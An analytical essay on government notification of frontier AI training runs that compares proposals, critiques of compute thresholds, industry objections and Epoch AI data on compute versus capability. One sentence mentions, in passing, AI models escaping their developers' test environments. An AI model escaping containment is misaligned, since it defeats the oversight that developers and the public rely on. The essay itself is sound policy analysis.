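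For a training run that has started or is coming up, the proposal would have the developer describe the model's architecture, the compute, how the data was collected and filtered, what the training rewards and which techniques it uses. An appendix on cybersecurity adds the cloud providers, the locations of the data centres and the known flaws in the software. This is far more than the EU's Article 52 requires or the BIS email would have contained. Only governments would see these details. Other developers would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but only if they contributed their own.

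Caputo (2025) doubts that the approach will last, but fairly sets out how officials could use a few months' warning. The size of a run gives a rough idea of how capable the new model will be, so a government that tracks runs can estimate how large an advance is coming, prepare for the risks it might create, and aim its tests at the few big companies responsible without burdening ordinary users. Kolt and colleagues imagine a report about new biological or cyber capabilities leading a government's national security experts to propose further tests or other measures.

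Bullock adds that it matters whether reporting is compulsory. Companies already shared some safety information with the American government in 2024, but they did so under voluntary promises that let them decide what to share and when. The BIS rule would have let the agency choose the questions, and companies that didn't comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

Kolt and colleagues also take the developers' worries seriously. A company that reports honestly may lose trade secrets, damage its reputation or hand evidence to people who want to sue it, while its competitors may keep quiet. They suggest fairly practical remedies. Commercially sensitive details would go only to governments, and reports that reach competitors could leave out the company's name. A law that made reporting compulsory could also protect companies from liability that arises from taking part. In a voluntary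 scheme, each company could pay a deposit when it joined and earn it back by reporting in good faith.

People in this camp don't claim that notification is enough on its own. Heim and Koessler describe compute thresholds as one tool among many. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds (duties that depend on what a model can do) would be better "misguided", because the two work together. They allow that capability may matter more in future. Sastry and colleagues warn that better chips and software will gradually weaken many compute-based measures, and that some of these measures could centralise control over an important technology. Kolt and colleagues say the receiving agency would need security good enough to protect the reports, staff who understand them, the authority and organisation to respond, and independence.

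Three of the ten authors, not including Heim, were at Google DeepMind when they did the work, so the proposals come partly from inside an AI company.

The premise behind all of this is that a notice identifies the right models early enough for somebody in government to make good use of it.

### Compute is the wrong thing to count

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) appeared while the American executive order was still in force, and called the thresholds then in use "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Critics of notification have cited the essay ever since. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, cited it within months in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024).

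Hooker then led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models, according to *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's summary of the evidence for policymakers. Two of the small models she cites as examples, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's. It isn't obvious whether the company would gain or lose from a threshold, though, since a high one exempts anyone who trains small models.

She first observes that small models have been catching up. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 beats BLOOM, which has 22 times as many. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best scores for models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. These comparisons are indirect evidence about compute because they use parameters, not FLOP, and a small model can still use a lot of compute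 if it trains on enough text.

Hooker gives several reasons for the trend. Cleaner and better-chosen data lets a developer train a model with less compute. Through distillation, a small model can learn from examples generated by a large one and become highly capable without a comparable training run of its own. A new network design could completely change the relation between compute and ability, which would make any existing threshold irrelevant.

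Much of what a model can do also comes from what happens after training. Developers can have it reason step by step, generate many answers and keep the best one, or look facts up in a database. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques improve performance by a factor of 5 to 20, and they add little or nothing to the training FLOP count. Someone could also paste sensitive biological data into a model that accepts very long inputs. Safety training, by contrast, may teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a threshold puts it in the same class as a model with the same FLOP that hasn't learned to refuse them.

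Hooker complained that the policies of 2024 did not specify how to count compute for mixtures of experts, several models averaged into one, or chains of models. The EU's guidelines of July 2025 have since dealt with another of her problem cases, a company that continues training someone else's model. A developer could exploit gaps in the rules. For example, the executive order's lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a company could keep its biological data just under half of the total and face only the general threshold. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, was already six times over the biological threshold but did not seem much more dangerous than its predecessors.

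Hooker's most basic doubt is whether anyone can say what the right threshold would be. A threshold makes sense if researchers can predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear. They can predict, with some difficulty, how accurately a larger model will guess the next word, but it is much harder to predict how that accuracy will translate into skill at particular tasks. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have changed erratically. Each data point in a study of these trends is a whole model, so researchers often have fewer than a hundred. She also points out that neither government explained why it chose 10^26 or 10^25 over some other number.

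She argues that fixed limits suit quantities that hardly change, such as birth weights. For AI, she would prefer a moving limit, with regulators examining roughly the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with other measures, such as tests for biological risk. The EU already uses a relative limit to define the risk of poverty, set at 60% of median income. Her scheme would send scarce government experts to models people are using now, which the 2024 thresholds almost entirely missed.

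It would also give up most of the early warning, since a developer can't know before training where a model will rank among the year's releases. Hooker's view implies that this is a small loss, because she doesn't think the warning is reliable. Her argument depends on the link between compute and risk being loose and changing too fast for occasional adjustments to the compute threshold to keep up.

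Later writers have mostly extended her list. Caputo argued that progress through ever larger pre-training runs seemed to be ending, with serious consequences for rules that depend on tracking those runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's argument and stresses distillation and fine-tuning that takes little compute as ways to stay below a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold could give regulators far too many models to look at. Its median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26.

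Dean Ball, the policy analyst who later criticised the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, added in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that AI companies already have good reasons to use less compute. He argued that a threshold gives them another reason, and so speeds up the move to lower compute use that undermines the threshold.

### Watch companies, or don't compel reports

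Ball went on to propose an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, accept that laws have to use rough proxies, but think that the properties of a single model make a bad one. Their main exhibit is OpenAI's o1, from September 2024. Many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to be far larger than GPT-4. Instead, o1 improved by learning to reason before it answered. The smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. (They use "training compute" for pre-training alone.)

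Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the threshold to get harder to apply. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, and it isn't obvious whether the repeated work counts. A model that kept learning while people used it would never finish its training run. A developer could also use a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then use that design to train another model that stays below it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is covered because of where its design came from. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but they worry that different states would choose different ones and that companies would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

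Notice of a training run doesn't help with dangers that don't come from the model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method. A developer might fail to vet its staff and hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish its own internal checks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. American regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulating the product makes sense for drugs, since what a manufacturer does later rarely makes a drug that has left the factory more dangerous.

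Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. The company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Between those reports, it might also have to disclose any big decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a serious risk. Nobody would need to define a "new model". In principle, a government could learn more about a run in progress from these disclosures than from the EU's notice. But the authors offer the law only as an illustration, and say they may disagree with each other about the details.

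Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a developer could not easily avoid the billion-dollar test by splitting its spending between several companies. Courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, they say, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, such a trick would be easy to spot. They have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models, whose developers the test would miss. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, apart from heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal works best if the most dangerous development stays with a few very big spenders.

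They also call a hybrid law a sensible intermediate step. Such a law applies to a whole company because it has trained one very large model. Legislators have since moved roughly that way with SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Another version would hand much of the work to the industry. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, officials in the executive branch have been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Under the design Lawfare describes, all frontier developers would have to follow the organisation's rules, and could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts.

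The groups that objected to the BIS proposal in October 2024 were less interested in a better trigger. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the whole rule. It called the use of the Defense Production Act an abuse and warned that reporting would burden developers, discourage innovation and threaten confidential business information.

The legal worry dates back to at least 1992, when President George H.W. Bush, whom Bullock quotes, remarked that peacetime surveys under section 705 of the Act would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" in business. Bullock answers that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

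Trade associations focused on the reporting workload and confidentiality. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) thought that BIS had considerably underestimated the hours involved, and asked for reports once or twice a year. It also objected to the use of email, because if a company encrypts an attachment and emails the password separately, anyone who gets into the inbox has both. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to keep the reports confidential and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. It also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), which is part of ITIF, feared that central reporting would discourage people from contributing to open-source AI.

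These objections all assume that the staff time spent on reporting and the secrets it exposed would outweigh what the government gained from it. Most of the groups asked for changes rather than withdrawal, so they can't have thought the problem was impossible to fix.

Not every advocate of small government now takes the Foundation's position. After AI models escaped from their developers' test environments, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the risks from frontier models "very much real" and said that complexity was no excuse for inaction. Cato was not endorsing notification, but its position differs from asking the government to withdraw its questions.

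### Notice without inspection is too little

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the BIS rule as a "promising first step". Its comment, Chaudhry (2024), *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, also asks for much more. Under the proposal, the government would have known little beyond what each company chose to tell it, and Chaudhry describes how even an honest report might mislead.

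Companies usually report an average of their red-team results, but a single biological attack could be catastrophic, so the rare bad result matters more than the typical one. Testers may also discard an odd result as a fluke when it is the first sign of a dangerous ability. Chaudhry therefore wants BIS to receive the raw data, including anything the testers left out. He also wants an anonymous profile of each tester, with their field, experience, type of employer and conflicts of interest, because a company might truthfully report that its testers found no biological danger when none of them knew much biology.

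Staff would get a confidential way to contact the agency. This is partly a precaution against companies that deliberately mislead the government. It would also help in more innocent cases, where researchers disagree about what a test means and the company reports the interpretation that suits it.

Other requests would let the government check reports against physical evidence. BIS would keep a register of large groups of advanced chips, and developers would report the hardware they used for each run. Chip makers would report large sales, and cloud companies would verify the identity of big customers and ask how they planned to use the computing power. In time, the chips might confirm their general location and record their use.

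Chaudhry goes further and suggests that software on the chips could one day enforce licences that would expire, or that the authorities could revoke if the owner used the hardware for something unapproved. The scheme would then give the government a way to stop a run as well as collect information about it.

Other writers would put the power to refuse directly into law. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme for the largest AI projects only, drawing on how American agencies approve drugs and aircraft. A developer would need a regulator's permission before large-scale training and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model after release. The notice would become an application, and the run could not legally start until the regulator approved it. Salvador acknowledges that some developers might deploy without permission, and that the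 regulator would have to decide what makes a model ready for release and find tests reliable enough to show it.

The strictest comparison is with nuclear power regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan place it at the far end of the range of possible rules, though they don't endorse it. It requires operating licences for each site, continuous inspections, strict safety procedures and security clearances for staff. A quarterly notification email looks very slight by comparison.

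The companies' own conduct has given new support to the case for enforceable standards. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments, or found a way around them, within two years. ARI also argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. Even a government that receives notice of a run and a full safety plan may therefore have no grounds to object to either.

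By August, ARI (2026) was saying that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on criteria it had not specified. If that is right, the American government has been blocking models without any regular system of notice or inspection to inform its decisions. ARI wants enforceable federal rules, so it probably wouldn't consider this a success.

Some people who argue for early notice also want closer supervision. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad safety principles, have regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up their own expertise. It assumes that regulators have limited knowledge but are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. Koessler is a co-author, and Anderljung also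 worked on Kolt's paper.

The argument for inspection and approval assumes that companies would sometimes go ahead when they shouldn't, and that an inspector can tell when that is happening. Unless both are true, a power to refuse doesn't help.

### Where the four positions part

Some of the disagreement is about how much power a government should have, and evidence won't settle that. Most of the rest is about five questions.

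- Does training compute pick out the models that matter? Hooker and Ball think that it does so less and less. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives a common reply: the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.
- How much can anyone know when the notice is due? Kolt and colleagues would collect a detailed description of a run before it begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and think that some may be indeterminate until the run ends or even later. Chaudhry would add a duty to report any unforeseen dangerous ability within a week of its discovery.
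- Do safety test results make a notice more useful? Chaudhry asks for all the raw data, while SIIA fears that too much material would hide what matters, and considers the science of testing for dangerous abilities still immature. Kolt and colleagues raise a different problem: a company that must disclose its results may decide to test less rigorously.
- Could a government tell that a report was false, or that one had never arrived? Kolt and colleagues would rely on penalties and independent auditors, and Chaudhry on records of chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the frontier companies are so few that evasion would be conspicuous.
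- What can a government do once it knows? Kolt and colleagues concede that an agency may be unable to protect, analyse or act on the reports it receives. ARI's account of blocked releases raises the opposite worry, that officials will act without explaining why.

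## How well training compute predicts a model's abilities

A notice of a training run gives officials one firm figure, the amount of compute, months before anyone can test the model. The figure is more useful the more closely compute predicts ability. Compute predicts ability fairly well among models built at about the same time with similar methods, but much less well between developers who use different methods or between models built a year or two apart.

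### What scaling laws predict

Researchers use a number called loss to measure how badly a language model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln(4), or about 1.39, the same as if it had always narrowed the choice to four equally likely tokens.

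A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many models. It usually has this form:

loss ≈ L + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, L is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove (text is never fully predictable), and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would shrink the removable part by about 11%. The loss falls slowly but smoothly, so a developer can fit the curve to small runs and use it to predict the loss of a large one.

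The evidence for this step is good. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, and larger runs clearly reach a lower loss. (Jaime Sevilla, one of the study's authors, also co-wrote the paper behind the chart, so the two aren't independent.)

Governments are interested in whether a model can find software flaws or help somebody make a pathogen, rather than in its loss as such. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks, though well enough to predict scores on existing benchmarks. Compute doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task.

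Steady improvement can look like the sudden arrival of an ability, partly because errors compound over the steps of a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 11% of its attempts. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. To predict when a model will become able to do a dangerous task, an official would have to know how many steps the task has and how reliable the model will be at each one, and neither can be worked out from a FLOP count.

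Training methods also affect a model's abilities. On GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues cite work in which specialised training on good synthetic examples raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Neither reached 80%, and small models seem to lack large models' flexibility across subjects. Erben and colleagues conclude that once a model has had enough pre-training, the choice of technique may matter more for a particular skill than the amount of compute. This is a problem for notification based on training compute, because the abilities that worry governments are particular skills.

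### The same compute, very different scores

Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from the data behind a comparison Epoch published in May 2026.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 2, 13B | July 2023 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 105 |
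| Llama 2, 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 131 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

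Among models from 2023, those trained with more compute scored higher, as expected from the scaling laws. Meta released two Llama 2 models on the same day, and the larger one used five times as much compute and scored about eight points higher. Epoch describes a gap of that size as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-4 used far more compute than either Llama 2 model and scored higher than both.

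*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the newsletter writer tmychow, makes a similar comparison using eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so better methods can't explain much of the difference between them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, improved on it by at least about as much as the Llama trend predicts, so bigger runs were still producing better models in early 2025.

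Among models from different teams and dates, however, ranking by compute no longer matches ranking by score. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.2 used almost exactly the same amount of compute, but their scores are about 16 points apart. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. This second comparison is less certain, because Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative and the error margins on both scores are several points wide. But even if that estimate were ten times too high, Kimi would have needed only about a ninth as much compute.

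### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5

A company's more capable models don't always use more training compute than its earlier ones either. OpenAI used to multiply training compute by about a hundred with each whole-number generation of GPT. At that rate, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch had to estimate both figures, but it is fairly confident which is larger.

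Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. New methods for teaching models to reason, which appeared around September 2024, let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustrative example, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train could match one that cost $200 million, with $2 million spent on post-training each.

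OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and the company was under pressure from rivals. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a big disaster.

An official who saw only the compute figures in each run's notice would have guessed wrongly whether GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 was better at coding. The figures would also have given a misleading picture of OpenAI's effort. Epoch thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A threshold that counts only the final run leaves those experiments out.

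Epoch expected the exception to be temporary. It argued that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute, and that further gains would then require larger runs again. Epoch therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 wasn't the only case, however. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to more than fiftyfold over the same period. Epoch's explanation is that the models trained with the most compute aren't necessarily the best, and it gives Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as an example. This weakens a common defense of compute as a predictor of ability, which is that the leading models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

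### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of ability developers get from a given amount of compute. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to somewhere between 16-fold and 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

The low estimate covers pre-training. It measures how much less compute newer models needed than older ones that predict text equally well. The high estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match a former leading model's score on ability tests is falling. A model can catch up through better post-training, better data, imitation of a stronger model or practice on public benchmarks, and most of this would hardly show in a measure based on text prediction.

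Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves also depend on which models are compared, as Epoch's index data show. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved nearly threefold a year. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet only three months later with an eighth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve some 4,000-fold in a year, which is absurd; the difference in compute arose because the two companies worked differently.

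To see what these rates would do to a threshold, suppose that some ability needs 10^26 operations today, and that efficiency improves g times a year. After t years the ability will need

10^26 ÷ g^t

operations. With a gain of 3 times a year, two years divide the requirement by 9. With 6 times a year, they divide it by 36.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
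|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The last two rows rely heavily on benchmark scores. A small model may match a large one's average score without having all of its abilities, so 2.8 × 10^22 is too uncertain to plan around. But even at the slow end of the range, with the compute needed for a given ability falling by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that only a run above the American threshold could produce in 2026 would be within reach of a run below the European one by early 2029.

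Efficiency gains haven't made the largest training runs smaller. Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to reinvest the savings in bigger models, and that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. They think this growth outpaced the gains in efficiency, but say the measurements are very uncertain because testing an improvement at the largest scale costs too much and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

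### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation is one of the main ways for a small model to catch up with larger ones. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. Distillation adds the probability that a stronger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities show which wrong answers were nearly right, so the smaller "student" model learns more from each passage. Someone who can only send questions to the teacher has to train the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

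Erben and colleagues would count the operations a teacher model performs while guiding a particular student in distillation, but not the operations used to train the teacher. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its own training takes 9 × 10^23 operations. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters would use another 2 × 10^24 to process the same text, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is 2.9 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26.

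If the company releases the teacher model, the authorities should hear about it anyway. If the company keeps the teacher for internal use, the authorities might not be notified of either model, because the duty to notify the EU is unclear in that case.

This catching up is easiest to see in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright. In an earlier comparison, for January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months, so if anything the leaders have pulled slightly further ahead.

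Open-weight models probably lag further behind the leading companies' models than public benchmarks suggest. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly on which the lag was about seven months.

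Several of the strongest open-weight models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3% below the threshold, but no outside estimate is precise enough to tell whether the model is above or below it.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that whatever appears at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This makes dangerous abilities harder to restrict, but it also makes notification more useful as a warning. If new abilities usually appear first in very large runs, notice of such a run also indicates what much cheaper models may be able to do a year later.

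### Two purposes that need different thresholds

A regulator can use a compute threshold to find the few largest new models and learn what is coming, or to try to find every model with a certain ability. Erben and colleagues list the choice between these aims as an unanswered question about the AI Act. Settling it would simplify most of the argument about compute thresholds.

A fixed threshold can serve the first purpose for a while, but it has to be raised as the largest runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate of 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would fall to a hundredth of it within about 18 months, and the regulator would receive notices about models from which it learns nothing new.

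A fixed compute threshold cannot serve the second purpose. The threshold would have to fall as training becomes more efficient, and each cut would also cover many older, weaker models that used as much compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator might then need extra conditions, such as a development date, to exclude those models. They regard lowering the threshold as a last resort and would deal with capable small models by other means.

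The AI Act leans towards the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is fixed, so it does not change with that definition as the most advanced models improve.

Governments could tie the threshold to the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute would catch about 15 models a year, and that this number would stay roughly stable, though with wide margins of error. A threshold at about a third would catch about 7. Erben and colleagues see several problems with such a rule. Developers couldn't plan around a threshold that depended on another developer's next run, and a leading company could shift it by choosing when to disclose a run. The rule would also miss models that had matched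 the leaders' abilities with less compute.

### How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Epoch named another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Two models on the list are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though its estimate is speculative. Epoch's May 2026 data add Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10^26, and no longer give a figure for Claude Opus 4.

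GPT-4.5 may belong above 10^26 as well. The list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, but tmychow puts it at ten times the compute of GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10^26. Disagreements of this size are normal because companies rarely publish the figure. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It worked out several of the others from the models' benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts scores.

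The counts should rise quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection counted new training runs, not later versions of the same model, and assumed that the largest runs would keep growing. Four months later, Epoch wrote that compute for the best models had grown more slowly than people expected, so the lower half of the 2027 range looks more plausible.

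### The replies to Hooker and the proposal for 10^26

Erben and colleagues answer each of Hooker's criticisms and concede a good deal. They accept that small models will come to do what once took much more compute. They argue that the threshold doesn't have to be lowered to catch these models, because the Commission can designate a smaller model based on its abilities and impact. The law does allow this, but designation depends on somebody noticing the model, so the regulator loses the early warning that notification was meant to provide.

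They agree that neither government gave a clear scientific justification for its threshold. They propose that the regulator decide how many of the most advanced models it can examine, then set the threshold to catch about that many, and they suggest the top 10 to 20. They answer the complaint that nobody has specified how to count compute for newer designs by pointing to the chip-based count. For the model-based count, they propose standard rules that will need regular updates.

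The study's answer on data quality is less satisfactory. Hooker objects that better data can replace compute, and the study replies that the threshold should be adjusted to reflect this. Better data would call for a lower threshold, but elsewhere the study advises against lowering it except as a last resort. To address the complaint that fixed numbers go out of date, the study recommends reviews twice a year or, better still, a permanent expert body that watches the trend.

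They mainly propose raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should focus on the newest ones. Their projection of how many models would exceed 10^25 by August 2026 was very uncertain, ranging from dozens to about 2,000.

Epoch's figures suggest that 10^26 was a poor fit for this aim, at least when the study appeared in 2025. Only two or three known models were above that threshold, rather than 10 to 20. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 was 6.6 × 10^25, so the threshold would have missed OpenAI's new flagship, a frontier model. A threshold of a tenth of the largest run would have been about 5 × 10^25, which GPT-5 would just have passed. The 10^26 threshold becomes a better fit as the number of very large runs grows.

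Erben and colleagues also say that compute thresholds would fail altogether if developers kept reusing the same pre-trained models and improved them through post-training that took little compute. Abilities could then advance while total training compute stayed about the same. They saw no sign of this, but Epoch's account of GPT-5 describes something quite close to it.

### What evidence would settle the question

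The most useful evidence would be reliable compute figures for recent models, compared with their test results. Outsiders mostly lack these figures. Epoch's May 2026 data give none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so public data are scarcest for the models that matter most here. The AI Office should be receiving the figures in its notices. A threshold that rises with the frontier would work if the Office found that the ten best models of each half-year were nearly all among the 15 or so largest training runs, but not if cases like GPT-5 kept appearing.

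Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A reliable figure for Astra's training compute would help to show whether GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5, was an exception or the start of a pattern.

To measure how fast efficiency improves, researchers would need to train large models repeatedly, removing one improvement each time to see how much it contributed. Companies have little reason to publish such results and academics can't afford to run the experiments, so Erben and colleagues ask whether the enforcement authorities could fund them.

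Governments could also track particular abilities. When a large model first shows a worrying skill, such as finding serious software flaws without help, testers could record how many months pass before a model trained with less than 10^25 operations shows it too. They would need private tests that developers can't practise on. A two-year lag would give governments time to prepare, but if the lag were four months, the notice of the original run would be nearly all the warning they got.

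## What a notice can say before training, and what changes afterwards

An earlier notice gives officials more warning, but it is based on rougher plans, and before training starts there is no model to test.

### Six points at which a developer could report

Erben and colleagues identify six points in a model's development at which the developer could report it. Companies keep most of this process private, so the study relies on limited public information and informal conversations with their employees. Its timings are approximate.

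| Point | When | What the developer knows | Value to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate parameter count, the most compute it could have | Longest time to prepare, very uncertain figures |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of training data, preliminary plan | Early notice with basic details, compute still uncertain |
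| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Results from small trial models, detailed settings | Better estimate, though the method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips set aside | Reliable estimate, little time to prepare |
| Start of training | First day | Actual speed and use of the chips | Direct measurement, after the developer has committed large sums |
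| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | Final compute | Exact figure, too late to prevent anything |

Meta's small trial models for Llama 3.1 405B belong in the third row. The model size and amount of text that Meta derived from them would have required 4.0 × 10^25 operations, about 5% more than the run used. A careful developer can therefore give a good estimate of a run's operations a few weeks before the run starts.

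Erben and colleagues prefer the fourth point, when the developer has committed its chips but spent little of the compute. They give three different lead times for what seems to be the same moment: days to two weeks before training in their table, one to three weeks in their summary, and three to four weeks in their recommendation. The longer figures may refer to the decision to allocate the chips and the shorter ones to the point when everything is ready, but they don't explain the difference.

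The difference matters because officials need time to prepare. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that takes four weeks to set up its tests and find experts, so it needs to hear of a model at least four weeks before the model is finished. Suppose a developer commits 100,000 H100s two days before a 29-day run and then uses the full two weeks that the AI Act allows. The notice arrives on about the twelfth day, when the cluster has performed some 4 × 10^25 operations and only 17 days of the run remain. With a lead time of four weeks, the same developer would have to notify two weeks before the start, and the regulator would be ready in time. For a run of several months, any of the three lead times would give the regulator enough time.

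### What officials can learn before training starts

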